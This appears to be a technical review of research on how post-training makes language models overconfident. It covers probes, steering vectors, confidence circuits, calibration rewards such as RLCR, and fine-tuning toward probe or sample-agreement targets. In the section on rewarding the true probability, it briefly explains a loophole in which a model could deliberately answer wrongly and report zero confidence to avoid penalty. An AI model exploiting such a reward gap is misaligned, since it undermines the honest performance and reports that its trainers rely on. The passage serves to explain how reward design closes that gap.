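*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared entropy neurons in base and post-trained models from the Llama and Mistral families and concluded that these neurons could not explain the difference in confidence. Entropy neurons would have been a convenient explanation because a single temperature can often correct much of the overconfidence after post-training. In each model, the researchers took the quarter of last-layer neurons with the largest weights and selected the ten with the most even effect on the logits. The selected neurons were largely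 the same in the base and post-trained models and had very similar weights.

This evidence doesn't fully support the conclusion. A neuron's effect depends on its activation as well as its output weights, and post-training could change earlier layers in a way that makes the neuron less active while its output weights stay the same. Comparing the neurons' activations in both versions of the model, or removing the neurons from both, would test this.

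*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) computed a next-token distribution at each layer to show where the sharpening happens, but it does not explain why. The gap between the top two logits was at most 0.3 through roughly the first 85% of the layers, then grew to more than 4 within three layers. A gap of 4 corresponds to odds of about 55 to 1. Base models rarely made confident factual errors with such large gaps (97 cases, or 0.4%). After post-training, there were 1,366 in Mistral-7B and 2,061 in Qwen3-14B.

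The small gaps in earlier layers don't prove that the model had no preferred answer there. Researchers usually read an intermediate layer's distribution with the logit lens, which applies the final unembedding matrix to a state that later layers would normally change first. An earlier layer could encode a preference for one answer in a form that this matrix doesn't pick up. The last layers can also improve calibration. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) cites work by Joshi and colleagues in which late layers corrected calibration on multiple-choice tests.

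The confident errors are difficult to correct at the output. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the better of two methods in *The Alignment Paradox* removed 27 of 324 such errors while keeping about 97% of the right answers. Many of the errors must therefore look much like right answers in the probabilities these methods use.

### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

When a model rates its answer, it cannot directly access the probabilities behind that answer. The decoder passes on only the chosen token, although later positions can still draw on the internal states that produced it. *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?* (Ni et al., 2024) suggests this lack of direct access as a reason why token probabilities matched correctness better than stated confidence did. In Gemma 3 27B, token probabilities explained only 10% of the variance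 in stated confidence, so the rating must come largely from something else.

Miao and Ungar propose that accuracy and stated confidence follow separate directions in the residual stream. In addition to their accuracy probe, they fitted a probe for stated confidence, using states from a prompt that asked only how confident the model was that it could solve the problem. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the accuracy probe explained up to 55% of the variance in accuracy on test questions, and the confidence probe explained up to 85% of the variance in stated confidence. The cosine between the two weight vectors stayed below 0.04 in every layer. They take this as support for their view that the readout is at fault.

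A cosine near zero is weak evidence for this. In a state of about 4,000 numbers, which is typical of models this size, the cosine between two random vectors has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{4000}$, or about 0.016. Values up to 0.04 are therefore not far from what unrelated vectors produce, and only a strong relationship would move the cosine far from zero.

Two probes can also have a cosine of zero and still make similar predictions. If $w_1$ and $w_2$ are their weight vectors and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the states, the correlation between their predictions is

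$$\frac{w_1^\top \Sigma\, w_2}{\sqrt{w_1^\top \Sigma\, w_1}\,\sqrt{w_2^\top \Sigma\, w_2}}$$

The cosine is the same formula without $\Sigma$, so it doesn't account for states varying much more in some directions than others. Suppose a state has two uncorrelated numbers with variances of 9 and 1. One probe adds the numbers and the other subtracts the second from the first. Their weight vectors, (1, 1) and (1, −1), have a cosine of 0, but their predictions have a correlation of (9 − 1)/(9 + 1), or 0.8.

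Miao and Ungar recognise part of this problem and offer better evidence in an appendix that the accuracy and confidence signals are mostly distinct. They found ten directions that predict accuracy and ten that predict stated confidence, then looked for the most strongly correlated combinations of the top five in each set. The highest correlation in any layer was 0.40, so even the best-matched combinations shared at most 16% of their variance. In most layers, the maximum was between 0.23 and 0.36. Removing the ten confidence directions left the accuracy probe with 72 to 96% of its original $R^2$.

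It is less clear that this shows the fault is in the readout. If a model's stated confidence barely correlates with its accuracy across questions, then accurate probes for confidence and accuracy will make nearly unrelated predictions, however the model produces its confidence. The geometry would look much the same whether the model fails to use a good internal estimate or draws its confidence from a different, worse one.

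### Asking for a rating and a solution together

The angle between the confidence and accuracy directions also depends on the prompt. Miao and Ungar computed a confidence vector by subtracting the average state for cases with low stated confidence from the average for cases with high stated confidence, and they computed an accuracy vector the same way. When the prompt asked only for a rating, the cosine between the two vectors rose to 0.26 at layer 21. When it asked for a rating and a solution, the cosine was negative in every layer and reached −0.63 at layer 15. Miao and Ungar call this reasoning contamination and suggest that the model wrongly treats signs of effort as signs that it is doing well.

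The name is misleading, because the researchers recorded the states at the end of the prompt, before the model had done any reasoning. The joint prompt also asks for the rating before the solution. The change must therefore come from the request to solve the problem or from some other difference in the wording. It is still a reason for caution about the main result, because the contrast vectors had a cosine of 0.26 under one prompt and −0.63 under another. A near-zero cosine between two probes is therefore not a fixed property of the model.

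### Turning stated confidence up and down

Miao and Ungar's steering experiments provide causal evidence that a direction in a model's internal state affects its stated confidence. They asked each question with 11 different notes, such as one telling the model that it was extremely uncertain about its mathematical abilities. For each question, they took the model's average internal state when it reported high confidence and subtracted the average when it reported low confidence. Adding the resulting vector raised Mistral-7B's average stated confidence on maths problems from 65% to 99%, and subtracting it lowered the average to 23%. A vector computed from maths problems also changed stated confidence on trivia and exam questions.

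These interventions were large. At the highest strength, the added vector was 75% as long as an average state, whereas Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma with vectors 6% or 15% as long. The vector also comes from comparisons within a single question, so it leaves out whatever makes the model more confident on one question than on another. It may represent an instruction to sound sure or unsure more than an assessment of the problem.

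Vectors from base models also changed the stated confidence of their instruction-tuned versions. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average fell from 88% to 39% at a strength of −0.5 and to 11% at −0.75. Miao and Ungar take this as a sign that post-training preserved the signal and damaged the readout. The experiment showed that the vectors could still change the stated number after post-training, but it didn't test whether the accuracy signal survived.

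A final experiment used the accuracy probe to set a target for each question and steered the base model's stated confidence towards it. On maths problems, this lowered ECE from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. The paper describes the improvement as four- to sevenfold, but these figures give a range of 3.4 to 10.6. Steering only moved the stated confidence towards the probe's estimate, which could have been reported directly. The experiment therefore shows that the probe is useful and that stated confidence is adjustable, but not that the model has its own unused estimate.

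### Looking for the source of high confidence

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, tried to identify the parts of a model that raise its stated confidence. They tested instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models with 3 billion parameters on PopQA (14,267 factual questions), MMLU, and NQOpen (questions from Google searches). Each model answered a question and then rated its answer from 0 to 99.

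The researchers took questions the model had answered wrongly and replaced its answer with the right one, leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. They measured the effect with a score equal to the average logit for the first digits of high ratings minus the average logit for the first digits of low ratings. The change in this score correlated with the change in stated confidence at 0.82 for Qwen and 0.73 for Llama.

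Replacing a wrong answer with the right one did not always raise confidence. To find the circuit, Zhao and colleagues used only cases in which the replacement sharply lowered confidence. For each connection between two components, they multiplied the difference in its signal between the two prompts by how strongly the score responded to that signal. The components with the highest totals were mainly feed-forward layers in Qwen, and both feed-forward layers and attention heads in Llama. When the researchers tested Llama's components one at a time, several early layers had no effect of their own, so the important components in both models were in the middle and late layers.

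Ablating the top 3,000 connections, less than 0.6% of the total, lowered the score by 74 to 79% on PopQA and NQOpen. Most of Qwen's top ten components were the same on all three datasets, and a 7-billion-parameter version had a similar circuit.

The circuit is less compact than a count of ten components implies, because nine of Qwen's top ten on PopQA are whole feed-forward layers, a quarter of all such layers in the model. Smaller units may do very little individually. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) tested 300 features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into many narrower signals. Removing one feature changed ECE by 0.0001 on average, and steering with the most useful features together did not improve calibration. This suggests that a few small parts do not control calibration, though it does not contradict Zhao and colleagues,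 who used a different method on a different task.

The search also cannot detect the simplest cause of overconfidence, a component that raises the score by the same amount whatever the answer. If a component always adds 5, its signal is the same in both prompts, so the difference and its ranking are both zero. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the circuit may impose high confidence by default, but their method finds only components that respond to a change of answer.

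### Whether corrected reports are informative

Zhao and colleagues then changed the top ten components at the last position of the prompt, where the model chooses its rating. Mean ablation replaced each component's output with its average from the prompts with substituted answers. Steering instead subtracted part of an average difference, which left more of the variation between questions intact. The table shows the results for Llama on PopQA. The last column is the Brier score minus the squared ECE.

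| Intervention | ECE | Brier | Brier − ECE² |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.570 | 0.495 | 0.170 |
| Steering, strength 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.146 | 0.142 |
| Steering, strength 0.6 | 0.020 | 0.161 | 0.161 |
| Steering, strength 0.7 | 0.027 | 0.163 | 0.162 |
| Steering, strength 0.8 | 0.031 | 0.163 | 0.162 |
| Mean ablation | 0.018 | 0.161 | 0.161 |

Mean ablation reduced ECE by 97%, but reporting the overall accuracy as the confidence for every answer would reduce it to zero, with a Brier score of accuracy × (1 − accuracy). Reporting any other constant confidence adds the square of the ECE to that score, so the last column shows what the Brier score would have been if the constant had equaled the overall accuracy.

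With mean ablation and the three strongest steering settings, the last column is 0.161 or 0.162. A constant report would produce this value at an accuracy of about 0.2, since 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Assuming the original reports were also nearly constant gives a similar accuracy, about 0.22. On this estimate, mean ablation lowered Llama's reports from far too high to about the right level but left them with little or no resolution.

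Steering at 0.5 had a higher ECE than mean ablation but a better Brier score than a constant report. If accuracy is 0.2, the resolution term of the Brier score must be at least 0.16 + 0.004 − 0.146 = 0.018, so the reports still distinguished between questions to some extent. The stronger interventions seem to have removed that information. Choosing a setting by ECE alone would lose it, because mean ablation has the lowest ECE.

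On PopQA, Qwen's ECE and Brier score were both 0.170 at a steering strength of 0.8. A model with an accuracy of 0.17 would get the same scores by reporting zero confidence in every answer. Reporting 0.17 every time would give a Brier score of 0.141. Qwen scored 0.130 at its best setting, so its reports there were informative as well as better calibrated than at 0.8.

On MMLU, the interventions appear to have changed the overall level of reported confidence and little else. At the intervention strength with the lowest ECE, the Brier score minus the squared ECE went from 0.236 to 0.237 for Llama and from 0.231 to 0.228 for Qwen. Comparing AUROC before and after each intervention would be a better test, but the evaluation uses only ECE and the Brier score.

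Changing the level of reported confidence doesn't require access to the model's internal states. Zhao and colleagues fitted Platt scaling to half of Llama's confidence reports on PopQA and reached an ECE of 0.008 on the other half. Platt scaling also had a lower ECE than the best steering setting in their three other comparisons. They present steering as a complement to such corrections, but these results mean that a low ECE after an intervention is weak evidence of having found the cause of miscalibration.

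### Does stated confidence ignore correctness?

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the circuit depends on which answer the model has committed to, and largely not on whether that answer is true. They base this on further substitutions in Qwen. For example, when the model gave Henry Feilden's occupation as "architect", they replaced this with the right answer ("politician"), another form of the right answer ("political leader"), a plausible wrong answer ("priest") or an unrelated phrase ("board game"). Across all cases, the four kinds of replacement lowered the score by similar amounts, between 7.7 and 8.7, and identified mostly the same components.

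This seems to conflict with the self-evaluation that Kumaran and colleagues traced in Gemma 3 27B, whose stated confidence distinguished correct from incorrect answers better than chance (AUROC 0.71).

The choice of cases explains much of the disagreement. Zhao and colleagues searched for the circuit in cases where the model was wrong and became less confident when it saw the correct answer. A person who sincerely believes that Feilden was an architect would also rate "politician" and "priest" about equally low. Any self-assessment based on the model's knowledge would fail in these cases, because that knowledge is wrong. The result therefore doesn't show that stated confidence is unrelated to correctness when the model's knowledge is sound.

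Zhao and colleagues ran the same search on the cases they had left out, in which substituting the right answer raised the model's confidence. They call this response truth recognition. They found a different circuit, made up mostly of attention heads, that shared none of the first circuit's top ten components. They take this as confirmation that the first circuit is specific to overconfidence. It also suggests that a right answer can raise the model's confidence rating through other components.

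The two studies may also describe different stages of the same process. In Gemma, the evaluation formed just after the answer and only later reached the position where the model produces its rating. Zhao and colleagues intervened only at the last position, and most of the important layers in Qwen were in the final third of the network. Those layers may only turn an existing evaluation into a number. Both studies found their main pattern in a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, so neither finding rules out the other.

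Zhao and colleagues' comparison with factual recall has the same ambiguity. The confidence circuit shared only three of its top ten components with the circuit that produces the answer, and they interpret this as a sign that stated confidence is disconnected from knowledge. But even a well-calibrated model would need some components to write a number that it does not use to write an occupation.

Model size and wording could account for some of the remaining differences. A model with 3 billion parameters that gets a fifth of PopQA right may evaluate its answers internally much less well than Gemma, which got 77% of its trivia questions right. When Zhao and colleagues tried three rewordings of the request for a rating, between six and eight of Qwen's top ten components stayed the same, but the average fall in the score ranged from 3.4 to 10.6. Miao and Ungar also cite a study by Seo and colleagues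 that attributes overconfidence to ratings that depend too little on the answer. The ratings depended heavily on the answer in Zhao and colleagues' cases, which they had selected for that reason.

A readout can also preserve the ranking of cases but get the level of confidence wrong. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, a forecasting model's stated confidence ranked its forecasts about as well as a probe did, but its level was wrong. Probes could rank forecasts this well at the end of the prompt, before the model had begun to reason, but some also got the level wrong. One type of probe was persistently overconfident, while another separated right forecasts from wrong ones equally well and was much better calibrated. Both types read the same model's internal states, so the difference came from how each converted those states into a probability.

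## What rescaling, sampling and training recover

A remedy that raises the AUROC of a model's stated confidence must draw on information the original numbers left out, while one that only lowers ECE may simply have moved the numbers to the right level. Comparing the two measures before and after each remedy helps locate where the differences between cases were lost.

### Rescaling

Temperature scaling and Platt scaling apply the same curve to every reported confidence, so two answers marked 95% still share a value afterwards. Isotonic regression is more flexible because it can fit any curve that never falls as reported confidence rises. That suits the forecasting model in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, whose stated probabilities were nearly calibrated below 0.5 and too high above it. But isotonic regression also leaves tied answers tied, and it cannot reverse the order of the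 others.

*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* fitted an isotonic curve to the confidence that Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, reported on trivia questions, then applied the same curve to three other sets of factual questions. ECE fell from 0.178 to 0.013 on the trivia and from 0.542 to 0.274 on the other sets. AUROC stayed at 0.825 on the trivia and about 0.71 on the others. The model got 73% of the trivia right but only 26% of the other questions, so the curve left its reported confidence on the others far too high. Their Brier score after the correction was 0.236, worse than the score of about 0.17 from reporting each dataset's overall accuracy for every answer.

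### Agreement among samples

Sampling raises AUROC because repeated answers reveal more of the model's distribution than a single answer does. In Podolak and Verma's experiment, semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones far better than stated confidence did, but it used an average of 218 tokens per question, compared with 15 for a confidence stated without reasoning.

Agreement measures consistency, though, and a model can be consistently wrong. If it names Sydney as the capital of Australia in all ten samples, the entropy is zero, the same as for ten right answers. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* also tested Qwen3-14B on multiple-choice questions with the options in four orders. When the model chose the same wrong answer every time, all the confidence measures in the comparison stayed between 0.65 and 0.89, including a probe at 0.67. A better readout would not fix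 these cases, since the internal signal is also wrong.

### Rewarding the true probability

Training can change how a model produces its stated confidence, if the reward is highest for an honest number. Squared error has this property. Suppose an answer has probability $p$ of being right and the model reports $q$. The expected penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The last term does not depend on the report, so the expected penalty is lowest when $q = p$. With $p = 0.7$, the average penalty is 0.21 for a report of 0.7 and 0.27 for a report of 0.95. Absolute error would not encourage reporting $p$, because its expected value, $p(1-q) + (1-p)q$, is linear in $q$ and the best report is therefore always 0 or 1. At $p = 0.7$, the expected absolute error is 0.30 for a report of 1 and 0.42 for a report of 0.7.

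A penalty on confidence alone has a loophole, because a model can deliberately give a wrong answer, report zero confidence and pay nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, close it by adding a point for a right answer. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). If $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is $c - (q-c)^2$, and its expected value is

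$$p - (q-p)^2 - p(1-p) = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The best report is still $q = p$, which has an expected reward of $p^2$, so an answer that is more likely to be right always earns more, and a deliberate error earns zero. The logarithmic score also makes the true probability the best report, but it can't replace squared error here. An honest report on an answer that is 60% likely to be right would have an expected reward of $0.6 - 0.67 = -0.07$, so a deliberate error would again earn more.

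The reward cannot supply information that the model lacks. A model that cannot distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones gets the highest average reward by reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence in each answer.

Damani and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of the two paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model had little chance of answering many of them. For each question, the model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and a confidence between 0 and 1. The test questions had both paragraphs. The table compares RLCR with ordinary training on right-or-wrong rewards, and the last three columns are averages over six other datasets in trivia, maths, science and common sense.

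| Model and source of confidence | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy, other sets | AUROC, other sets | ECE, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, stated | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, stated | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, token probability | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
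| RLCR, stated | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

After ordinary training, ECE equaled the share of wrong answers, so the model must have stated nearly 100% confidence every time. RLCR lowered ECE and raised AUROC on HotpotQA and elsewhere, with almost no loss of accuracy.

On HotpotQA, the model trained with right-or-wrong rewards stated a useless confidence, yet the average probability of its answer tokens had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly above RLCR's. The model's token probabilities already separated right answers from wrong ones, but that difference was lost when the model stated its confidence as a number. On the other datasets, RLCR did better than both the token probabilities and the classifier, a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B trained only to predict correctness. Damani and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that one model can use the same internal representations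 to solve a problem and to rate the solution, but they don't test this reason separately.

RLCR works less well when the training data are maths problems. On maths tests, it raised AUROC from 0.47 to 0.67 and lowered ECE from 0.26 to 0.10, with accuracy near 73% under both rewards. On other subjects, AUROC rose only from 0.52 to 0.60, and ECE was still 0.25. A variant first trained to imitate 500 uncertainty analyses by DeepSeek-R1 reached AUROCs of 0.78 on maths and 0.66 on other subjects, but its accuracy on other subjects was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for plain RLCR.

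Later work has kept this reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends it to include confidence stated during the reasoning. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) uses $2q - q^2$ for a right answer and $-q^2$ for a wrong one, which is the RLCR formula multiplied out. In that paper, training made a model much less confident in its wrong answers. This improved resolution only if the model's confidence in its right answers fell by less.

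### Reasoning before the rating

RLCR changes the reward and also has the model write an analysis before its confidence rating. To separate the effects of these two changes, Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip the analysis and asked the model trained with right-or-wrong rewards to write one.

| Model | ECE | Brier | ECE, other sets | Brier, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
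| RLCR without analysis | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Right-or-wrong reward with analysis | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The reward accounts for most of the improvement. This comparison has no AUROC, but the Brier scores suggest that the analysis adds some resolution. At the RLCR model's accuracy on HotpotQA, giving every answer the same confidence would yield a Brier score of about 0.24 at best. The model scored 0.23 without the analysis and 0.21 with it.

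Other experiments found larger benefits from reasoning. In Podolak and Verma's experiment, forcing a DeepSeek model to reason for 500 tokens raised the AUROC of its stated confidence to 0.80. The model's average confidence stayed near 95% for right answers and fell to about 80% for wrong ones, so its reports became more informative but were still too high. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) reports that reasoning models are better calibrated than ordinary ones and that their calibration improves as they reason. Ordinary models also improved on both datasets and all three measures of confidence after seeing three examples of slow, exploratory reasoning.

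The contrary evidence is substantial. The model trained with right-or-wrong rewards reasoned before every answer, yet its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* reports an AUROC of only 0.53 for Ministral-3-8B, another reasoning model, on the difficult factual questions of SimpleQA. Damani and colleagues cite work by Mei and colleagues, which found that deeper reasoning could make models more overconfident but that introspection could help.

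The content of the reasoning may explain the difference. Podolak and Verma gave DeepSeek's reasoning to a second model, which reconstructed very similar confidence levels from the text alone. This suggests that the stated number largely summarises the alternatives that came up in the reasoning. If so, reasoning that considers only one answer would add little, however long it is.

Reasoning is a less efficient source of confidence estimates than sampling. Using about 220 tokens per question for each method, Podolak and Verma found an AUROC of 0.72 for stated confidence after reasoning and 0.88 for semantic entropy. But answers after reasoning were more accurate, at 55% compared with 37% for the most common of ten short answers.

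Training a model to state its confidence can also change how it reasons. *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (2025) describes models trained only to state a confidence label. After training, 20% of their outputs included some checking of their own work, up from under 1.5%.

### A pre-registered failure and its rescue

Supervised fine-tuning can change the confidence a model states with less compute. A researcher estimates how often the model gets each question right, writes that figure after the answer as its confidence, and trains the model on these examples. Cacioli tried this on Gemma 3 4B in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (April 2026). He filed the method, measures and decision rule before taking even baseline measurements, so he could not adjust them to suit the results.

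The untrained model gave near-maximum confidence in 97.7% of its answers to 1,000 trivia questions and got 57.2% right. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554. A probe on a middle layer reached 0.837, so that layer contained information about correctness that the stated confidence didn't reflect.

Cacioli drew ten answers to each of 2,000 other trivia questions and counted the right ones. Questions with no right answers got a target of 5%, those with ten got 95%, and the rest got targets in between. Cacioli planned to keep only questions whose most common answer was right, to avoid training the model on false statements. Cacioli also trained a control model on the same answers, with the targets shuffled between questions.

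The planned method failed. AUROC fell to 0.509, accuracy fell to 49.6%, and the share of near-maximum reports rose to 98.4%. The decision rule required Cacioli to stop.

The filter caused the failure. Of the 2,000 questions, the model got all ten samples right on 963, all ten wrong on 729, and a mix on the other 308. The filter kept only questions where most samples were right, which removed 893 questions, including every question with a 5% target. Nearly every remaining target was 95%, so the model could fit them by writing 95% for every question.

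Cacioli then repeated the training on all 2,000 questions, a change that was not in the plan.

| Training | AUROC, trivia | Accuracy, trivia | Near-maximum reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.554 | 57.2% | 97.7% |
| Right majority only (planned) | 0.509 | 49.6% | 98.4% |
| All questions (unplanned) | 0.774 | 49.7% | 49.8% |
| All questions, shuffled targets | 0.501 | – | – |

The result with shuffled targets shows that learning the answer format was not enough. The trained model had learned something about which questions it would get wrong, and it applied this to new questions. ECE probably fell too. Answers marked 95% were right 77.1% of the time and those marked 5% were right 22.3%, which implies an ECE of about 0.18, compared with roughly 0.4 before training.

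After the rescue, the model's stated confidence was almost always 5% or 95% rather than graded, and its AUROC fell on questions of medium difficulty. Its answers also changed and were often worse, so part of the overall rise in AUROC may come from answers that were easier to judge. The paper reports a gain of 0.168 (95% interval 0.132 to 0.203), although the two AUROCs differ by 0.220. The result comes from one model and one training run.

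The method's targets count correct answers, so a user without an answer key could not compute them. The paper instead describes the method as compressing sample agreement into a single report, and it credits agreement with an AUROC of 0.999. But agreement would give a question with ten identical wrong answers the same score as one with ten correct answers. The count of correct answers predicts almost perfectly whether the next answer will be correct because the sampled answers to most questions were either all correct or all wrong.

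On the MMLU exam questions, AUROC rose from 0.535 to 0.616 and accuracy from 54.2% to 77.4%. Cacioli calls the jump in accuracy suggestive. The answer format also changed, and only 66 of the 498 replies from the shuffled control were readable, so the control can't show what caused the jump.

Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Sampling to Cognition*, address another weakness of such targets. A model that repeats one wrong answer ten times and a model that gives ten different wrong answers both score zero out of ten. Their measure also accounts for how varied the wrong answers are and how often the model declines to answer. Their training method, CogAlign, aligns the model's stated confidence with this measure. They report better calibration on six question-answering datasets without loss of accuracy, but they do not specify in the abstract whether this means a lower ECE, a higher AUROC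 or both.

### Training towards a probe

A probe can supply the training targets instead. Cacioli's later preprint, *Making LLMs Say What They Know*, applies this method to eight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Probes on seven of them had AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.88, while stated confidence averaged around 95 to 99%. The training uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and learns small additions to them.

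After training, stated confidence in models of up to 32 billion parameters recovered 91 to 115% of the probe's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. AUROC averaged 0.836 for Llama 8B, 0.801 for Qwen 7B and 0.771 for Mistral 7B over six training runs each. At 70 billion parameters, training closed 66% of the gap, but only when Cacioli read confidence from the probabilities of the confidence tokens, as digit weighting does. The gains held on two other factual datasets, with AUROCs of 0.757 and 0.834. Training mainly improved resolution, and Platt scaling afterwards reduced ECE to 0.042.

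Cacioli concludes that the original fault lies in how information reaches the confidence token. Patching internal states at that position transferred the effect of the training in both directions about 90% of the time, while patching in the middle of the question had no effect beyond chance. The patching left 83% of the answers unchanged. These results support the conclusion, but the training also changed the feed-forward layers, so it may have improved the internal estimate as well as how that estimate reaches the output.

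*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* compares several kinds of target on Qwen3-14B. For each trivia question in the training set, the researchers sampled 20 chains of reasoning and used a probe on the hidden state just before each answer to estimate the chance that it was right. They replaced every stated confidence in the text with that estimate, discarded examples whose tone no longer fitted the number, and trained the base model on 10,000 of the rest. For example, in one chain the model named York as the first UK European City of Culture, when the right answer is Glasgow, and the researchers replaced its stated confidence of 85 with the probe's estimate of 66.

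| Source of stated confidence | ECE, trivia | AUROC, trivia | ECE, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.178 | 0.825 | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| Trained on unchanged confidence | 0.159 | 0.814 | 0.522 | 0.723 |
| Trained on share of samples that agree | 0.063 | 0.876 | 0.236 | 0.753 |
| Trained on share of samples that are right | 0.093 | 0.878 | 0.227 | 0.747 |
| ConfTuner | 0.048 | 0.913 | 0.125 | 0.815 |
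| Trained on probe estimates | 0.024 | 0.928 | 0.113 | 0.783 |
| Trained on average probe estimate per question | 0.012 | 0.930 | 0.099 | 0.785 |

All the methods that supplied new confidence targets lowered ECE and raised AUROC. Training on unchanged confidence did little, so the targets matter more than the extra training. *ConfTuner* applies a squared-error penalty to the model's probabilities for the confidence numbers, using graded answers and no probe. It had the highest AUROC on the other datasets, but its confidence numbers were sometimes inconsistent within a reply. In replies that also included a confidence in the reasoning, the final number differed from it by more than 20 points in 28% of cases, compared with 0.1% for training on probe estimates.

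Counting correct samples is a more accurate way than the probe to estimate how often the model answers a question correctly, but the counts were a worse training target. To find out why, the researchers made hybrid targets. Targets that combined the probe's ranking of the examples with the sample counts' values gave an ECE of 0.145 on the other datasets. Targets that combined the counts' ranking with the probe's values gave 0.233, no better than the counts alone. The probe's ranking probably works better because it depends only on what the internal states contain, so a model can learn to reproduce it on new questions, while the counts also include variation that those states don't encode and the model can only memorise.

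The recovered information is mostly about questions rather than individual answers. When a question had both right and wrong samples, the probe's AUROC for telling them apart was only 0.650 in Qwen and 0.637 in Ministral. Picking the answer with the highest probe score was about as accurate as picking the most common answer. The average estimate per question works well as a target because it removes differences between samples that the probe measures poorly.

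A probe can also be used outside training. *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence* (2026) places one between the answer and the confidence rating, where it estimates whether a confident answer is wrong. The estimate then controls changes to later attention heads. Unlike a fixed steering vector, this method could lower one of two equally high ratings and leave the other high.

Stated confidence is somewhat connected to internal uncertainty even before any of this training. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* compared the stated confidence of Llama-3.1-8B with how the model spread its probability over the answer options in a separate run. In this test, the two matched better than chance in the pre-trained model, and the match improved after instruction tuning and again after LoRA training.

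### Wording that follows agreement

Models can also learn to express their uncertainty in words without an answer key. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* drew ten answers to each training question, measured the share that did not contradict a given answer, and rewrote that answer with a matching phrase. For instance, an agreement of 0.6 became "likely", and anything above 0.9 became "certain".

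For OLMo2 13B, the faithfulness score (cMFG) rose from 0.52 to 0.78. With a prompt to hedge, the score reached only 0.58. Scores on two other datasets were 0.76 and 0.77. Accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points. The evaluation does not measure AUROC or ECE, and a model that hedged every sentence equally could score 0.75.

*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) uses prompts alone. One model writes instructions based on ideas from human metacognition, and another model receives them as its system prompt. Across 19 models and 10 datasets, faithfulness improved by up to 61%, and human judges preferred the results to those of a simple request for hedging 83% of the time. For a model that starts near 0.5, a 61% gain would mean a score of about 0.8, again only slightly above what uniform hedging can achieve. When Liu and Cohan later told models that they were good at sensing their own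 uncertainty, the differences between the models' hedging phrases shrank, so a better faithfulness score does not necessarily mean better resolution.

Liu and colleagues also found that methods for matching confidence to accuracy can make wording less faithful. The two aims conflict when a model repeats the same error across samples. Faithful wording would sound certain because the samples agree, while wording calibrated to accuracy would sound doubtful.
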